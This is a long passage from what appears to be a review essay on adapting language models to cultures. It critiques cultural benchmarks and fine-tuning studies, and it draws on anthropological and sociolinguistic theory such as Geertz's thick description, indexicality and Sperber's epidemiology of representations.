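In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Antoni Czolgowski and Abel Iyasele tested whether a Chinese model represents Chinese people best. They used a survey question about how important God is in a person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. They described 63 kinds of people by country, sex, age and education, and asked each model to answer 100 times as each kind of person. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which wasn't in the latest survey wave. The table gives the distance between the models' answers and people's, where 0 is a perfect match.

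| People described | Bielik, from Poland | Gemma, from the United States | Qwen, from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.348 |
| Chinese | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.436 |
| Slovaks | 0.249 | 0.306 | 0.286 |

None of the models matched its home country best, and Qwen was furthest from Chinese respondents. This gives little support to the idea of a home advantage, but one question and one model per country can't settle the matter. China is also easy to match on this question. About half of Chinese respondents chose 1, so a model that always answered 1 would be only 0.20 away from them. The paper's description of Gemma also conflicts with its figures. According to the paper, Gemma answered 7 for nearly everyone, but the Chinese average was 2.8, so that would put Gemma at least 0.47 from China instead of the reported 0.199.

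Czolgowski and Iyasele then trained Bielik and Qwen on the five groups each had matched worst, all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. The training questions didn't cover religion, so the question about God tested whether the training generalized to a new subject.

Bielik's distance from its five target groups fell by 16.8% on average, but its distance from the Chinese groups rose by 50.2%. The five groups it matched worst, which had all been American, were now all older Chinese people. Qwen moved further from four of its five target groups.

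Bielik probably learned to give higher numbers for almost every group, which suited religious Americans and Slovaks but not secular Chinese people. If it had learned about Americans in general, it should also have improved on the 12 American groups left out of the training, but it improved on six and got worse on the other six. An adapter trained on shuffled answers would have shown how much of the change had nothing to do with culture, but the study didn't train one.

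#### Countries the model hasn't seen

Arif and colleagues trained their three models on advice that fitted the documented norms of 67 countries, then tested them on those countries and eight others left out of the training. After training, Llama's advice fitted the norms more often, by 11.8 percentage points for the 67 countries and 6.8 points for the other eight. For Gemma and Qwen, the gain on the eight new countries was about 80% of the gain on the 67. Most of the improvement therefore didn't come from learning facts about particular countries. The models may have learned to apply information from their earlier training, or simply to write the kind of advice that the judges accepted.

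This training also made the models more likely to accept false norms. When the prompt contained a false norm, the share of Llama's answers that fitted the Atlas fell from 17.3% to 5.7%. The researchers then added examples in which the correct response was to reject a false norm. The share rose to 85.4%, and was just as high for the eight new countries. However, the rate at which Llama followed true norms fell from 93.3% to 86.9%. The researchers warn that such a model might also dismiss someone who accurately describes a custom in their own community.

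### When only the proxy improves

A model can score better on the measure a developer chose without becoming more useful to the people it is meant to serve. The table compares the proxies used in the main studies and how far each test went beyond the material used for adaptation.

| Method | What defined the group | What success meant | The furthest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropological prompting | Country and five or six personal details | Matching survey answers | The same kind of question |
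| Value personas | Ten answers about values | Matching national averages | Other questions from the same survey |
| Norms in the prompt | Country | Advice that fits the Cultural Atlas | Norms from the same source |
| Steering | Country and language | Choosing the local option | From names to customs, with little gain |
| Survey and story training | Language and country | Recognising offensive language | A different task, with mixed results |
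| Training on the worst-matched groups | Country, sex, age and education | Matching answers about God | Other groups, many of which got worse |

The gains were generally clearest when the test resembled the adaptation material. A company that wants to forecast survey answers has good reason to use value personas, but a better forecast is weak evidence that a chatbot will give better advice. *From Surveys to Narratives* is one of the few studies here to test a task quite different from the training.

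A model can also adapt too far, giving every user from a country the most recognisable version of its culture. Veselovsky and colleagues had five models write 30 stories from each of 24 prompts. Naming the country made every model's stories more alike, and another model judged them more stereotyped. For example, stories set in Turkey might always include tea and a bazaar, though many Turks spend the day in an office drinking coffee.

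The people who build these systems have tried several ways to reduce stereotyping. Abels and colleagues worded their value sentences to prevent careless inferences, such as assuming that someone who opposes homosexuality is conservative about everything. Predictions of people's answers were less accurate without this precaution, which is evidence that stereotyping can reduce accuracy as well as cause offence.

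Veselovsky and colleagues recommend steering because it produced more varied and less stereotyped stories than naming the country did. The measured similarity between Turkish stories was 0.396 with no country named, 0.434 with the country named and 0.411 with steering. But steering had a weaker effect on the model's answers, so the stories may have been less stereotyped partly because they were less adapted. The judge was a language model, and the researchers acknowledge that people from these cultures should evaluate the results.

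Another remedy is to train on behaviour instead of opinions. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) describes training on conversations in which models play people in social situations, because people learn much of their culture by interacting. This brought several models closer to the values people report in surveys. But a language model wrote the conversations, so if it portrays Koreans as always deferring to their elders, the new model will learn that stereotype.

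In *CALM*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier methods for treating culture as fixed background knowledge and say that prompting gives brittle results. Their system looks for signals such as honorifics, tone and indirectness, infers a cultural identity from them, and revises any answer that doesn't seem to fit that identity. They report better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks.

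However, their training still depends on fixed labels. It makes the model's internal representations of texts from the same culture more alike and those of texts from different cultures less alike. If people in Lisbon and Madrid refuse an invitation in much the same way, the training still rewards the model for representing their refusals differently. The revision step could cause a similar problem. In one of their examples, an assistant upsets a user from Varanasi, a Hindu holy city, by recommending beef. Avoiding beef is a sensible first guess there, but many Muslims also live in Varanasi, and one of them might ask for a beef recipe.

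Developers can test for this kind of harm by trying an adapted model on people who differ from their country's average, such as a secular Jordanian or a devout Swede. The average score can rise because advice improves for typical Jordanians, even if it gets worse for secular ones. The test should also include users who have said what they want, because a model that still recommends the national custom to them is not adapting to the user.

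## Anthropological theory: culture as meaning, and the case against lists of traits

Nearly all the studies described so far need a right answer for each group, such as a documented custom or an average rating. Many anthropologists would object to using such answers, whatever the scores, because they think the meaning of a custom depends on who follows it, with whom and on what occasion. In their view, a list of customs leaves out most of what makes them cultural.

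Anthropologists have also struggled to define culture. In *The Interpretation of Cultures*, the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1973) counted eleven definitions in a single chapter of a respected introduction to the subject, including "learned behavior" and "a way of thinking, feeling, and believing". He proposed a narrower definition of culture as the "webs of significance" that people have spun and now live in. In his view, an anthropologist interprets those webs much as a critic interprets a poem.

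### Winks, sheep and cockfights

Geertz took his best-known example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys quickly close their right eyelids. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A third boy parodies the wink to amuse his friends. A camera would record the same movement in all three cases. Ryle called a report of the movement alone a thin description. A thick description explains what the boy is doing, such as mocking someone's clumsy wink, and writing one requires knowing the conventions the boys share.

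A longer example comes from Geertz's field notes. In 1912, robbers attacked the shop of a Jewish trader named Cohen in the highlands of central Morocco and killed two of his visitors. Under a local trade pact, Cohen could claim four or five times the value of the stolen goods. He, an allied Berber sheikh and some armed men seized the flocks of the robbers' tribe. After long talks, the tribe agreed to pay 500 sheep. But the French, who had recently occupied the area and banned such pacts, accused Cohen of spying for rebels, jailed him and took the sheep.

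A thin description of the raid would be that armed men took some sheep. Cohen and the sheikh were claiming compensation, and the other tribe understood this and negotiated instead of fighting. The French thought Cohen was dealing with their enemies. If a benchmark included a question about whether it is acceptable in Morocco to seize another tribe's sheep, its creators would have to pick one of these readings, although they all came from people in the same hills. Geertz's version is also an interpretation. He heard the story in 1968, and he described such data as "our own constructions of other people's constructions".

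Geertz also criticised a view very close to the one behind today's knowledge tests. The anthropologist Ward Goodenough had defined a society's culture as whatever a person must know or believe to behave acceptably to its members. An anthropologist could then, in principle, write the culture out as a set of rules. Geertz answered that nobody would confuse a Beethoven quartet with its score, or with the skill needed to play it. He also distinguished winking from knowing how to wink, though winking requires that knowledge. On this view, a model that could state every Korean rule for greeting an elder would have knowledge that Koreans need to take part in their culture, but it wouldn't have the culture itself.

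This is a good argument against equating knowledge with culture but a weaker one against testing knowledge, because a chatbot that doesn't know the rule for greeting an elder can't help anyone follow it.

Geertz's most famous essay, *Deep play* (1972), describes cockfights in a Balinese village where he arrived in 1958. On the surface, two birds with metal spurs fight to the death while men bet on them. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) summarises the layers of meaning that Geertz added. The cocks stand for their owners' manhood. Women can't take part, and many of the men who do are leading members of the community. Some show loyalty to their allies and protect their standing by betting a substantial part of a year's income, which looks reckless to an economist. Geertz called the fight "a story they tell themselves about themselves".

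Even some people who admire the method criticize the essay. *Thick description* is meant to give detail about particular people, but *Deeper Play* (2015) objects that Geertz gives very little of it after the first few pages. Readers therefore have few ways to check his conclusions about "the Balinese". The women outside the ring, for instance, might have described the same fights differently.

### What a thick answer adds

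In one NormAd story, Michael clears his plate at a friend's dinner party, although guests in Egypt should leave a little food. When the prompt names Egypt and asks whether his behavior is acceptable, a model gets full marks for the single word "no".

A thick answer would explain what the empty plate means to the host. She might think she has served too little and feel ashamed in front of her other guests. If Michael is an old friend, she might take it as a compliment or a joke about his appetite, and if he is a foreigner on his first visit, she might ignore it. These are only possibilities, and a real thick description would have to come from people who know such dinners.

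The extra detail helps in practice. A guest who knows only the rule will leave two spoonfuls of rice, but one who understands the host's worry can also praise the food, or reassure her after clearing the plate by mistake. For other questions, a thin answer is enough. A driver who asks whether Indian law allows tinted car windows doesn't need to know what they mean to other drivers.

### Cultures without clear edges

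Geertz warned against looking for a whole nation in one "typical" small town. He wrote that anthropologists study *in* villages rather than studying the villages themselves. The same warning applies to a benchmark that relies on five people from a capital city.

Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson (1992), in *Beyond "Culture"*, also questioned the nation as a unit. A world map shows countries as separate blocks of colour, and people speak of "Indian culture" or "Thai culture" as if each block contained one. Anthropologists had drawn similar maps on a smaller scale, which gave every tribe its own territory. Such maps don't work well for farm workers who spend half the year in Mexico and half in the United States, or for some people who stay at home. Gupta and Ferguson quote a young white reggae fan who asks, "who do I belong to?" The fan was half Scottish and half Irish, and grew up in Birmingham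 among Caribbean, Pakistani and African neighbours.

They argue that the link between a people, a place and a culture looks natural only because states and national elites have worked to make it look that way. Schoolchildren, for example, learn from maps that France is where the French live.

Gupta and Ferguson also argue that contact can create cultural differences, not only blur them. Their main example is the San-speaking !Kung of the Kalahari desert. In *Nisa* (1981), Marjorie Shostak described them as one of the last traditional societies of gatherers and hunters, isolated until the twentieth century. Edwin Wilmsen later argued that San-speaking people had dealt with their neighbours as far back as the evidence goes, and had often owned cattle. In his account, their poverty and apparent isolation were recent, and came from losing their property and becoming an underclass in a wider economy.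 Other specialists have disputed parts of this history. But if Wilmsen is broadly right, a benchmark that listed foraging as an ancient San custom would present a result of dispossession as tradition.

National differences can be real even if their origins are political. Statistical evidence that regions often resemble others in the same country fits a political explanation quite well, since people under one government usually share laws, schools and broadcasters. Gupta and Ferguson also accept that the idea of a homeland matters greatly to many migrants and anticolonial movements. Dropping nationality from tests would therefore leave out something that people use to understand themselves. Researchers would do better to record when the data were collected and include people who have moved.

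Lila Abu-Lughod (1991), in *Writing Against Culture*, went further and criticised the concept of culture itself. She began with feminists and "halfies", her word for people whose national or cultural identity is mixed through migration, education abroad or parentage. A halfie who becomes an anthropologist can't easily divide the world into "us" who study and "them" who have a culture. Abu-Lughod argued that anthropologists enforce this division whenever they generalise. If they write that "the Bedouin" value honour, they leave out quarrels and doubts, and make Bedouin people seem to follow a script, unlike the writer's own neighbours. She wanted anthropologists to write instead about particular people, who argue, hesitate and change their minds.

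Her concern fits some of the evidence on language models. When Veselovsky and colleagues named a country in a request for a story, the stories became more alike and, as rated by another model, more stereotyped. However, her remedy is more useful to writers than to developers. A portrait of one Bedouin family could show that a chatbot's portrayal of the Bedouin is too simple, but not which of forty groups the chatbot serves worst.

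### An audit of cultural benchmarks

In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used this tradition to examine 20 benchmarks for language models. They picked the benchmarks by hand, preferring close reading to broad coverage, and sorted them by four ways of framing culture. Culture as knowledge means facts about foods, holidays and the like. Culture as preference means shared attitudes, usually taken from surveys. Culture as dynamics means what people perform in a particular situation, through talk, stories and emotion. Culture as bias appears in tests for stereotypes about groups. They found that most of the prominent benchmarks relied on the first two.

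They also identified six faults and marked which benchmarks had each one. The counts below come from adding up the ticks in their table.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Entries with a tick |
|---|---|---|
| Platform bias | Text from Reddit, X or Wikipedia overrepresents Western, urban and male users | 20 |
| Nations as cultures | Everyone in a country gets the same norms | 6 |
| Annotators as representatives | A few people speak for a whole group | 16 |
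| Simplified morality | Rating scales replace reasoning about a situation | 7 |
| Assumed consensus | The majority's answer becomes the correct one | 6 |
| Missing context | Questions leave out history, politics and tone | 4 |

Some of their examples show tests wrongly treating a region or a language as one culture. SeaExam, a test for Southeast Asia, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. LLM-GLOBE, a test of values, treats Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture", which ignores Arabic speakers elsewhere.

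#### Errors in the table

The table is unreliable. It has 21 rows, although the audit is supposed to cover 20 benchmarks. One row is for "CoCo-LM", but the matching reference is a 2021 paper by Yu Meng and colleagues on a method for training language models, which isn't a benchmark. Removing it would leave 20 rows, but AlKhamissi and colleagues also cite it as an example of culture as dynamics, the framing closest to their own view. The table marks Moral Stories, another of their examples of that framing, as missing context.

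Only six entries have a tick for treating nations as cultures. NormAd and CulturalBench are not among them, although NormAd gives each of its 75 countries a single set of rules and CulturalBench has questions about named countries. CulturalBench also has no tick for assumed consensus, even though it keeps only questions on which at least four of five local people agreed.

The table also conflicts with the text elsewhere. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise BBQ, a test of stereotypes, and CASA, a test of AI agents that use websites, for missing context, but neither has that tick in the table. They credit the anthropologist Franz Boas with rejecting lists of traits, then cite the same 1911 book as an example of the trait-list approach.

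The table has no stated rule for awarding a tick, so it isn't reliable evidence that six of 20 benchmarks confuse nations with cultures. The true number is higher, because the clearest omissions are benchmarks that make this mistake but aren't marked for it. Correcting them would strengthen the criticism of the field.

#### The remedies

AlKhamissi and colleagues want social scientists to help lead projects from defining the problem to the final evaluation. Community members should help write the scenarios, and researchers should observe how a model handles competing norms in an open-ended exchange. Researchers should also treat the nation as one of several layers of identity, alongside local and migrant communities. For example, a researcher could compare what "authority" means in a country's courts, sermons, protests and everyday conversation, instead of looking for one national meaning.

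Annotators, the people who label the answers, should be able to explain their labels and dissent. Researchers should record where people disagree and let communities decide which disagreements matter. The existing system FLEAD models each annotator's judgements separately so that the majority's judgements don't override the others. Finally, AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend combining all four framings of culture.

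They didn't test these remedies, and some would be expensive. A project with resident anthropologists and community workshops would probably cover far fewer places than NormAd. But publishing every annotator's answer costs very little, and it would let other researchers check whether a group shares an answer key, as Romney and colleagues did with beliefs about illness in Guatemala.

### Can a researcher score a thick description?

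Vo and Koyejo (2026), in *CURE*, tried to turn thick description into a test. They gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, questions from four datasets in two formats. In the thin format, the model only judged whether some behaviour was acceptable. In the thick format, it also had to explain its answer or give advice. GPT-5 graded each explanation on one quality, which depended on the dataset:

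| Dataset | What GPT-5 graded | Range of scores (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd | Does the explanation include every essential part of the norm? | 0.40–0.55 |
| SpecNorm | Does it fit the subgroup, such as a religious minority? | 0.39–0.58 |
| CASA | Does it interpret a symbol correctly? | 0.54–0.79 |
| CultureBank | Does it connect the person, the situation and the norm? | 0.30–0.81 |

Vo and Koyejo's results are more mixed than their conclusion that thin tests systematically overestimate what models understand. On macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, the models averaged 0.74 in the thick format and 0.67 in the thin one. They usually scored higher in the thin format only when every question counted equally. The low grades for the models' explanations reveal a weakness that yes-or-no answers hide, but these grades measure something different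 from accuracy, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show an overestimate.

These explanations may not be thick. For NormAd, GPT-5 was instructed to approve an explanation only if it clearly matched or paraphrased the reference norm, including its scope. "In Egypt, a polite guest leaves a little food" would pass, but an explanation of why an old friend might clear his plate as a compliment could fail for changing the scope of the rule. The explanations that pass are therefore longer versions of the thin answer. The grades for symbols come closer to Geertz's idea, since they require the model to explain a meaning and apply it to the situation.

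Comparing GPT-5's grades with human ones doesn't solve this problem. Three trained annotators graded 400 responses, and GPT-5's grades correlated with theirs at 0.72 to 0.81. This is good evidence that GPT-5 applied the instructions much as people did, but it can't show that responses graded highly under those instructions demonstrate cultural understanding. The three annotators also couldn't have first-hand knowledge of the customs of all 145 countries in SpecNorm. Qadri and colleagues, whose approach Vo and Koyejo adapted, had members of the communities concerned do the judging.

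Geertz thought that interpretations could be assessed. He complained that interpreters often treat their work as self-validating, so that a reader either sees the point or doesn't, and he wrote that for a would-be science "this just will not do". But he rejected coherence as the main test, because nothing is as coherent as "a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story". Language models are also very good at producing coherent stories. His test was whether an account distinguishes winks from twitches, and real winks from imitations.

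A benchmark could use that test. Researchers could write several versions of Michael's dinner. He would clear his plate in all of them, but he could be a close friend, a prospective son-in-law or a guest who has just quarrelled with the host. Egyptians would explain what each version means to them, and the model would score well if its interpretation changed where theirs did. The score would still be a number, but it would depend on meaning in context.

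#### Models as interpreters

In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) propose using language models to write thick descriptions. They argue that large institutions mostly process numbers, so a hospital tracks readmissions and length of stay but has no good way to take in what an illness means for the families and jobs of thousands of patients. Until recently, only people could write or read thick descriptions, which was too slow to do on a large scale.

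They acknowledge five difficulties. A description must preserve context and leave room for rival interpretations. It should combine the experience of insiders with the distance of a scholar. It must distinguish what something means to a person from how much it matters to them. And it must allow for changes in meaning, including those the models cause.

Their most concrete proposal is to automate qualitative coding, the usual way social scientists turn descriptions into data. A researcher studying distress on social media might write a paragraph on how enraged people use punctuation, then rate each post from 0 to 3 for signs of that usage. Kommers and colleagues want a model to devise and apply a suitable scheme for each new situation, while professional coders check a sample.

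This brings back the numbers that the paper's title warns about. A rating of 2 can still be useful if it is kept with its description, because a patient or nurse can read the description and object. If the hospital keeps only the ratings, it has a new thin measure produced by a more impressive method. Kommers and colleagues recognise that such a system might only make standardisation harder to notice. They also worry that, if it works, a government could use it to interpret personal writing on a large scale and find dissidents.

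Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, tested the simpler half of this proposal. They gave seven models definitions of 115 features to look for in 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. The best model scored only 0.41 on F1, which combines the share of features a model found with the share of its reports that were correct. Models did fairly well on visible actions such as dancing, and badly on psychological discomfort and emotional intensity, which require interpretation.

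One expert had coded nearly all of these features, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable disagreements. The tested models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, were given no worked examples, and newer models may do better. Even so, their task was easier than the one Kommers and colleagues have in mind, because people had already written the thick descriptions and the coding scheme.

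### The case for comparison

Myung and colleagues found that models do much worse on questions about Ethiopia than on questions about the United States. They found this gap because they asked the same questions everywhere. Anthropologists' accounts of one household in Addis Ababa and another in Chicago, however good, would not have revealed it. The objection that AI serves poorer countries badly is also a comparison, so it needs some common measure to support it. Without one, a company could answer every complaint by saying that each culture is unique.

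Interpretation also relies on common categories. To call a movement a wink, an observer needs an idea of winking that covers other cases. Geertz worked in Indonesia and Morocco, and he expected concepts from one study to help with the next. But he did not think theory should seek general laws, and wrote that it should help anthropologists "not to generalize across cases but to generalize within them".

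Many anthropologists reject even that limit. Goodall and colleagues criticise "interpretive exclusivism", the position that scholars should interpret cultures and not explain them, which they say has become an orthodoxy. They point to comparative research on music, witchcraft beliefs and how hunter-gatherers learn from one another, much of it based on a large archive called the Human Relations Area Files. They do this kind of research themselves, so their account gives one side of the dispute. But a company that takes the advice to hire an anthropologist might get nearly opposite recommendations depending on which one it hires.

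The study by Goodall and colleagues also shows that coding features for comparison can leave out what they mean. One feature is synchronous praying, defined as two or more people voicing thanks or praise together in a rhythmic, repetitive way. A coder enters 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. Mourners at a graveside and protesters facing the police could both get a 1. This is enough to count how often people pray in unison, but a visitor couldn't use it to decide whether to join in. Simple categories can also be hard to apply. For six features of this kind, agreement between pairs of human coders averaged 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

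Anthropologists have another reason to distrust shared categories in the history of their own discipline. Schmer-Galunder writes that anthropology developed its most influential concepts largely in the service of colonial administration. Anthropologists classified peoples and translated their practices into terms that outside officials could use, and they often mistook one culture's logic for a universal one. She writes that AI researchers today, like anthropologists in 1920, are confident in their methods and mostly unaware of what their classifications do to people. She wants the affected communities to have more authority over how others interpret them.

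The comparison is unfair to researchers who have criticised their own field's use of countries and surveys, as Hershcovich and colleagues did in 2022, but it is still a useful warning because old categories easily pass into new datasets. Gupta and Ferguson report, following Wilmsen, that the label "Bushman/San" came out of colonial efforts to sort people into tribes and had existed for barely half a century when Wilmsen wrote. A researcher who adds a row for the San to a benchmark can at least find out who drew up the category and whether the people in it use the name. The benchmark should also record any disagreement among them.

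## Sociolinguistic and cognitive theory: culture as interaction or as transmission

If colonial record-keeping can produce a category such as "Bushman/San", researchers need a better account of how people come to share a culture. Many linguists think people create and revise cultural identities as they talk and act together. Some anthropologists and psychologists focus instead on how ideas and habits spread from person to person. Researchers can count and trace these ideas and habits much as they would cases of a disease. The two accounts require different tests of language models.

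### What researchers admit about their own tests

In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) defend the linguists' account. They first surveyed 57 papers on culture in language technology, published from 2022 to 2024, and noted the limitations each team acknowledged. Of these papers, 36% used nationality as a proxy for culture. The most commonly acknowledged limitation was covering too few cultures (40%). Others were a proxy too coarse to capture variation within a group (28%), possible stereotypes in the data (14%), and static data when culture changes (12%).

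These percentages measure how often researchers mention a problem, which can be far less often than it occurs. Almost every benchmark is a fixed set of questions, so many more than 12% must be static. Zhou and colleagues picked the papers to illustrate the field and don't claim to cover all of it.

They point out that developers' aims conflict. A system should adapt to a user's culture without stereotyping the user. Some dialect speakers, for example, want software to understand their dialect but not to write in it. A system should also cover many cultures but know each in detail. Zhou and colleagues attribute the field's difficulties to its lack of a shared theory of culture.

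### Five principles and a quarrel

The theory they recommend comes from *Identity and interaction* (Bucholtz and Hall, 2005), which defines identity as "the social positioning of self and other". Early sociolinguists sorted speakers by class or gender, much as researchers now sort chatbot users by country. Later sociolinguists studied smaller local groups, and then how individuals use speech, clothes and make-up to present themselves.

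Zhou and colleagues quote a quarrel that the linguist Norma Mendoza-Denton described between two Latina high school students from rival gangs. Lupe asks Patricia, in Spanish, what she is looking at. Patricia tells her not to speak Spanish to her, because Lupe's Spanish isn't good enough. The quarrel can illustrate all five of Bucholtz and Hall's principles:

- **Emergence** means that people create identities by interacting. Lupe uses Spanish to present herself as Mexican, so her identity is partly a result of how she speaks.
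- **Positionality** means that people have identities at several levels at once. Each girl is Latina, belongs to a gang and, for the moment, is challenging the other.
- **Indexicality** means that words and other signs point to identities, as Spanish here points to being Mexican.
- **Relationality** means that identities get their meaning from other identities, including through judgements about who is genuine. Patricia treats Lupe's claim as fake.
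- **Partialness** means that every account of an identity is incomplete. Lupe may have chosen Spanish partly on purpose and partly from habit, and another observer might have noticed different things.

The girls disagree, but both reinforce the idea that speaking Spanish matters to being Mexican. A benchmark entry saying that Mexican Americans speak Spanish would leave out the question of whose Spanish counts.

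### Pop, soda and two separate facts

Zhou and colleagues rely most on indexicality. Midwesterners in the United States often call a fizzy drink "pop", while many other Americans say "soda". If a customer orders a pop, the word is evidence that she comes from the Midwest. Linguists call this a first-order index.

Many Americans also know that Midwesterners say "pop". Linguists call this belief about Midwesterners a higher-order index, and it is separate from the usage itself. Someone from Boston who never says "pop" can hold the belief, and a child in Ohio can say "pop" every day without knowing that it marks her as Midwestern.

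The two kinds of fact can diverge. People describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious, hospitable and keen on sport. That image grew out of the city's immigrant, working-class past, but many residents now work in health care or higher education. A model could learn the image perfectly and still be wrong about many residents.

The same sign can also mean different things on different occasions. In a study by Elaine Chun, Asian American high school students sometimes put on a "foreign" way of speaking. A student might use it to help her immigrant parents understand her, or to mock someone at school.

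### Does mining text yield only stereotypes?

Some projects, such as CultureBank, collect cultural knowledge from online discussions. Zhou and colleagues' strongest claim is that these projects can learn only stereotypes. Their argument has four steps:

1. The projects collect text in which people discuss cultures, such as posts about culture shock, and turn it into statements of the form "In this group, this belief is widely accepted".
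2. People write such posts about practices they have noticed and associate with a group. The posts record higher-order indices and leave out whatever nobody thinks to mention.
3. The sociolinguist William Labov defined a stereotype as a form of speech that people openly comment on.
4. The projects therefore learn stereotypes, and mainly those of the people who wrote the posts.

The second step fits Eriksson and colleagues' finding that models predict national attitudes to kissing, which travellers often comment on, better than attitudes to reading a newspaper.

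The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because "stereotype" is a technical term here. "Midwesterners say pop" is a stereotype in Labov's sense, although it is true of many Midwesterners and insults nobody. The argument shows that the projects haven't checked their statements against what people do, not that the statements are false. Zhou and colleagues then soften the claim, writing that such projects study stereotypes "primarily" and the cultures "only incidentally". This version is easier to defend, since a researcher can learn something about a group from an accurate stereotype.

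The argument also depends on who is writing and what they are doing:

| Kind of evidence | Example | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' comments | A traveller posts about table manners in Japan | Yes |
| Members' descriptions of their group | A Greek informant names the usual school snack | Partly |
| Members' reports about themselves | A survey respondent says how important God is in her life | No, though she may want to make a good impression |
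| People simply acting | A customer writes "two pops, please" | No, but the researcher needs to know where she is from |

Members of a group know it at first hand, so their descriptions are better evidence than a traveller's. But their descriptions can still differ from their behaviour. In Borah and colleagues' study, some Brazilians approved of accepting a host's coffee but would have declined it themselves. The World Values Survey mostly avoids this problem because it asks people about their own lives and opinions, and researchers tally the answers.

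Language models learn from text of all four kinds, including letters, recipes and quarrels in which nobody mentions culture. Zhou and colleagues' argument therefore counts against lists of mined facts, but it doesn't show that a model has learned only stereotypes. The wording of the prompt may matter more. A prompt that begins "In Egypt, a polite guest…" resembles the start of a comment about Egyptians, so the answer may reflect what people say about Egyptians more than how Egyptians behave.

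Zhou and colleagues accept that mined data are still useful, because higher-order indices usually develop from real first-order ones and so carry some information about behaviour. Mined data can also supply the stereotypes a model needs to interpret, for example, a joke about a Pittsburgher.

### Localization, and users nobody can list

Zhou and colleagues think that culturally competent systems are still far off, and that much current work would do better to aim for localization, which means adapting an application to a specific audience. Software companies translated menus and buttons long before any program could translate arbitrary text well. Similarly, a developer can make a shopping agent follow religious dietary laws without first giving it a general understanding of religion.

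To localize a system, the developer has to say what it is for, who will use it and how it should behave towards them. In a health chatbot, grouping users by medical literacy may be more useful than grouping them by nationality. Two patients from the same town may differ in whether they know the word "hypertension", and the developer can easily add an explanation for the one who doesn't. The right amount of adaptation also depends on the application. A recipe app can suggest local substitutes for an ingredient, but a health chatbot that guesses a patient's beliefs from her background may stigmatize her.

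Some ways of speaking don't suit software. Zhou and colleagues cite a podcast script generated by Google's NotebookLM, in which one host mentions old films "your grandma might watch" and the other agrees that the acting was more dramatic. This would build rapport between two people, but it doesn't work coming from a program that has no grandmother. A chatbot that claimed to have grown up with the same festivals as a user would have the same problem.

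The medical literacy example is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues don't test it. A developer would need to compare the benefit of explaining terms with the benefit of adjusting for nationality, and would still need to know which country's health service a patient uses.

The proposal is much harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, because its developer can't list the audience and one user may ask for a recipe, a condolence letter and advice about a rash. The developer could localize the most common tasks one by one, or leave localization to the hospitals and banks that build on the model. But many people use the assistant directly and never mention where they live, and localization provides no standard for the answers they get.

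It also loses the comparisons between countries that a common test allows. Companies may localize first for the audiences most able to pay, and then nobody would measure how everyone else fares. For unknown users, the assistant needs something closer to the meta-cultural competence Saha and colleagues propose, such as recognising when to ask a question before giving advice.

#### Communicative ecologies

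*Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) draws on more than 50 papers to propose a different unit of study, the communicative ecology. This is the set of social and technical conditions in which people produce, interpret, translate and evaluate language, including institutions, scripts, media and communities. Hindi in a court judgment and Hindi typed in Latin letters to a cousin would belong to different ecologies, although a typical benchmark has a single row for Hindi.

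Under this proposal, researchers would report who wrote their questions, whether the questions were translations and which groups they left out. They would combine multiple-choice questions with open ones and add conversations or tasks on real websites. Native speakers would review the results, and the researchers would publish any disagreements. Anyone who adapted a model would say where the training data came from and which groups the change made worse off. Researchers would update the questions as customs change and claim competence only in the settings they had tested.

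The ecology is a good checklist but a less useful unit of measurement, because Bagheri Nezhad gives no rule for where one ecology ends and the next begins. Two researchers could divide Chennai into different ecologies and get different scores for the same model. Bagheri Nezhad uses the term mainly to discourage people from equating culture with any single variable, and reports no experiment testing whether the fuller protocol predicts users' experience better.

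### Ideas that spread

In *Author's presentation of Explaining Culture*, the French anthropologist Dan Sperber (1996) calls his approach to how ideas spread an epidemiology of representations. He distinguishes mental representations, such as one person's memory of a story, from public productions, which others can perceive, such as a telling of that story. Each telling creates new memories, which can lead to new tellings.

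Sperber (2001), in *Conceptual tools for a natural science of society and culture*, compares a piece of gossip with the tale of Goldilocks when people only told it aloud. Carol tells Bob that she made a fuss at the supermarket. Bob tells Ted that she made a fool of herself. Ted confuses this with another story about Carol, and Alice remembers only that Ted accused women of behaving absurdly in shops. People also heard, remembered and retold Goldilocks, but it spread much further and stayed recognisable. For Sperber, this is all that makes the tale more cultural than the gossip, so there is no sharp line between cultural and individual ideas.

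Stories and recipes can last even though people rarely copy one another exactly. Sperber and Claidière (2008), in *Defining and explaining culture*, explain this with the example of a foreign stew that cooks adjust to local tastes. Suppose the original recipe has ten chillies, local people prefer two, and each cook moves halfway from the recipe she learned towards that preference. The number of chillies falls from ten to six, then to four, three and two and a half. The recipe settles near two chillies, although no cook copies it accurately, because they all change it in the same direction. Sperber calls such a point of convergence an attractor.

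How quickly people forget an idea also affects how widely it spreads. Sperber and Claidière imagine two equally popular jokes from a television show. Within a month, 20% of the people who know the first joke forget it, while 80% forget the second. If 100 people start with each joke and everyone who knows one tells one new person a month, the first joke's audience changes by a factor of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 each month, and the second's by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. After three months, about 410 people know the first joke and about six know the second.

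#### Counting variants

Researchers on cultural evolution use more elaborate models of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007), they typically define culture as information that people learn from one another and that can affect their behaviour. They count how many people have each variant of a belief or practice, and study why the numbers change. On this definition, a group's culture is a summary of what its members have learned. If 60% of a town give bangles to new parents and 40% give clothes, a description of the town's culture should include both figures.

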